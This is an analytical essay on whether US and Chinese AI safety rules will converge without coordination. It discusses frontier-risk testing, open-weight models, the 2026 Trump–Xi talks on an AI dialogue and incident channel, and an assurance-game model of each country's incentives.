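Anyone with the right software can check whether a picture from China carries a hidden label, but it is much harder to check whether a Chinese company tested a model for weapons misuse and acted on the result. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. American companies would share unreleased models with their government, and GCSP expects governments to classify some evaluations. Each side therefore has to guess what the other does. In the assurance game, neither side follows the rules if each puts the chance that the other will follow them below one half.

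Some of the secrecy is deliberate. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value talks with China partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to disclose little.

Severe risks also involve different agencies. Consumer and content regulators wrote or enforce most of the rules on labels, deepfakes and chatbots, and they published texts that foreign drafters could read. On severe risks, the state security ministry has become prominent in China. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with Beijing, and the Commerce Department restricts chip exports. These officials treat the other country as a competitor or a threat. Bessent said in November that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used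 in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Nobody abroad can copy a classified test, so a shift to these agencies would cut Chinese drafters off from the published research and law they have learned from.

So far the shift is partial. The CAC supervises the committee that writes China's safety framework, and New York's financial regulator will register the largest developers. As long as bodies like these lead, foreign drafters will have published rules to read.

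### Open model weights

Chinese companies are seeking wide global adoption with cheap models that anyone can download, while most leading American models run only on their developers' servers. This affects which safety rules can work. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user, report an incident within 72 hours and withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't reliably do any of this, and anyone with the file can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Most protection for open models therefore has to come from testing them before release and being willing not to publish them.

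A rule of that kind would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies reach much of the world through open models. These models are also useful in diplomacy. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua University, praises China's emphasis on open source as a benefit to developing countries. Every capable model that China releases openly without a weapons test also makes American tests less useful.

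This difference may be shrinking. Bessent said in September that the United States needs more open models to counter China's. If both countries come to rely on open weights, they will face the same problem, but each will also have a commercial reason not to address it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Governments that won't adopt a rule alone can negotiate one. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

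Trump made a state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. According to Chow, the two sides agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. That month Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Officials also held talks on AI that month while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to the headline of Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

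Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the first official text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House's wording is nearly identical, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says "by November". Neither text commits either government to adopting a rule, and the protocol on rogue actors is not among the eight outcomes.

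On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said their approaches "will not always converge" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi himself spoke more generally, calling for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.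 relations* (2026). The same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel still lacks public details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. AsiaOne's report on the meeting's results doesn't mention the channel. In September, Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told China Daily that practical arrangements could name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notification.

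### Why an agreement would not show uncoordinated convergence

If the talks succeed, American and Chinese safety rules could become much more alike, but through coordination. For example, both countries might require developers to report break-ins within 72 hours to supply the information the channel needs. Those rules would match because officials had agreed on them, so they would be no evidence that either country would have acted alone. Success in Miami or later could make it impossible to tell whether incident-reporting rules would have converged without coordination.

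Exchanges of test methods are harder to classify. If Chinese officials learned from the dialogue how Americans test for weapons misuse, and later added a similar test to China's filing procedure without having promised to, they would be copying. Outsiders would need drafting records to tell such copying from a private understanding.

California has no part in these talks. If its safety law and China's grew more alike, that would happen without coordination unless Congress or a federal agency had first written the agreed terms into federal law.

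The two governments are negotiating over severe risks, which fits the incentive argument. They didn't need to negotiate over labels, because neither depended on the other's promise. In the assurance game, talks can help by raising each side's confidence that the other will cooperate above one half. But so far the leaders have agreed only to measures that require little of either country. An alert channel doesn't slow any company down, and generals have their own reasons to keep control of weapons. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". Sacks thought it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

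### Replies to the incentive argument

The calculation assumes that a country loses 4 by acting alone, but nobody has measured that loss. The early access in Trump's June order lasts at most 30 days, a short delay for a model that took months to build. If the loss were 2, acting alone would bring a net gain of 1, and a country would adopt the rule even if its rival did not.

The calculation also treats each country as a single decision-maker. California's legislators answer to Californians, who bear only part of any loss of national advantage, so the state can adopt a rule that a president would refuse. This may explain why the binding American safety laws come from states. A federal law overriding state laws would therefore matter more for safety rules than for labeling rules, since it would leave the decision to the officials who worry most about China.

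A serious incident could lead both governments to adopt a safety rule separately. Suppose a cyberattack by an AI system, or an outbreak that someone caused with a model's help, raised the value of the rule from 3 to 5. A country that adopted it alone would then get 5 − 4 = 1, which is better than 0. A country that adopted it alongside its rival would get 4, which is better than the 1 or 3 it would get by staying out. Each country would therefore adopt the rule whatever the other did, as with labels. The incident need not happen in both countries, since Chinese officials wrote rules on companion chatbots partly in response to an American death.

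This reply depends on both governments blaming the technology. If attackers used a Chinese model against American hospitals, Washington might restrict China's access to chips without placing new rules on its own developers. A fake video that caused riots in a Chinese city would probably lead to stricter content rules, which California would have little reason to copy.

An AI incident could also lead to a treaty. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors, although GCSP points out that the aviation, nuclear power and public health sectors adopted prompt reporting without waiting for treaties. A similar treaty after an AI disaster would make US and Chinese rules more alike by agreement, whereas the optimists predict that the rules will converge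 without one.

### Observations that would decide between the two cases

| What to watch | Supports convergence without an agreement | Supports the case against it |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing tests | The CAC adds weapons misuse or loss of control without having promised to | The tests still cover mainly content at the end of 2028 |
| Rules that delay or block a release over severe risks | One country keeps such a rule for a year or more while the other has none | Officials drop or suspend the rule and cite the rival |
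| Chinese developers' promises | Several publish limits that would stop a release | None do, or they do so only after a deal between governments |
| Open weights | Both countries bar the release of weights that fail a weapons test | One or both promote open release without such a test |
| Response to a serious incident | Each government soon regulates its own developers | Accusations and export controls, or a treaty |
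| Drafting records | Drafters cite foreign laws, research or standards | Drafters cite the talks, or agencies keep the rules secret |

Rules on releases are the most direct test of the incentive argument, which predicts that neither country will keep a costly rule alone. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power could provide that test if Congress passes the bill. If the Commerce Secretary suspended an American model while Chinese companies kept releasing comparable ones, and the suspension stayed in force despite complaints, that would be strong evidence against the argument. If no such rule appears, the result will be harder to interpret, because ordinary lobbying could also have stopped it. The reasons officials give in vetoes, hearings and consultation documents would then be the best evidence of whether competition with the other country or lobbying by their own companies had deterred them.
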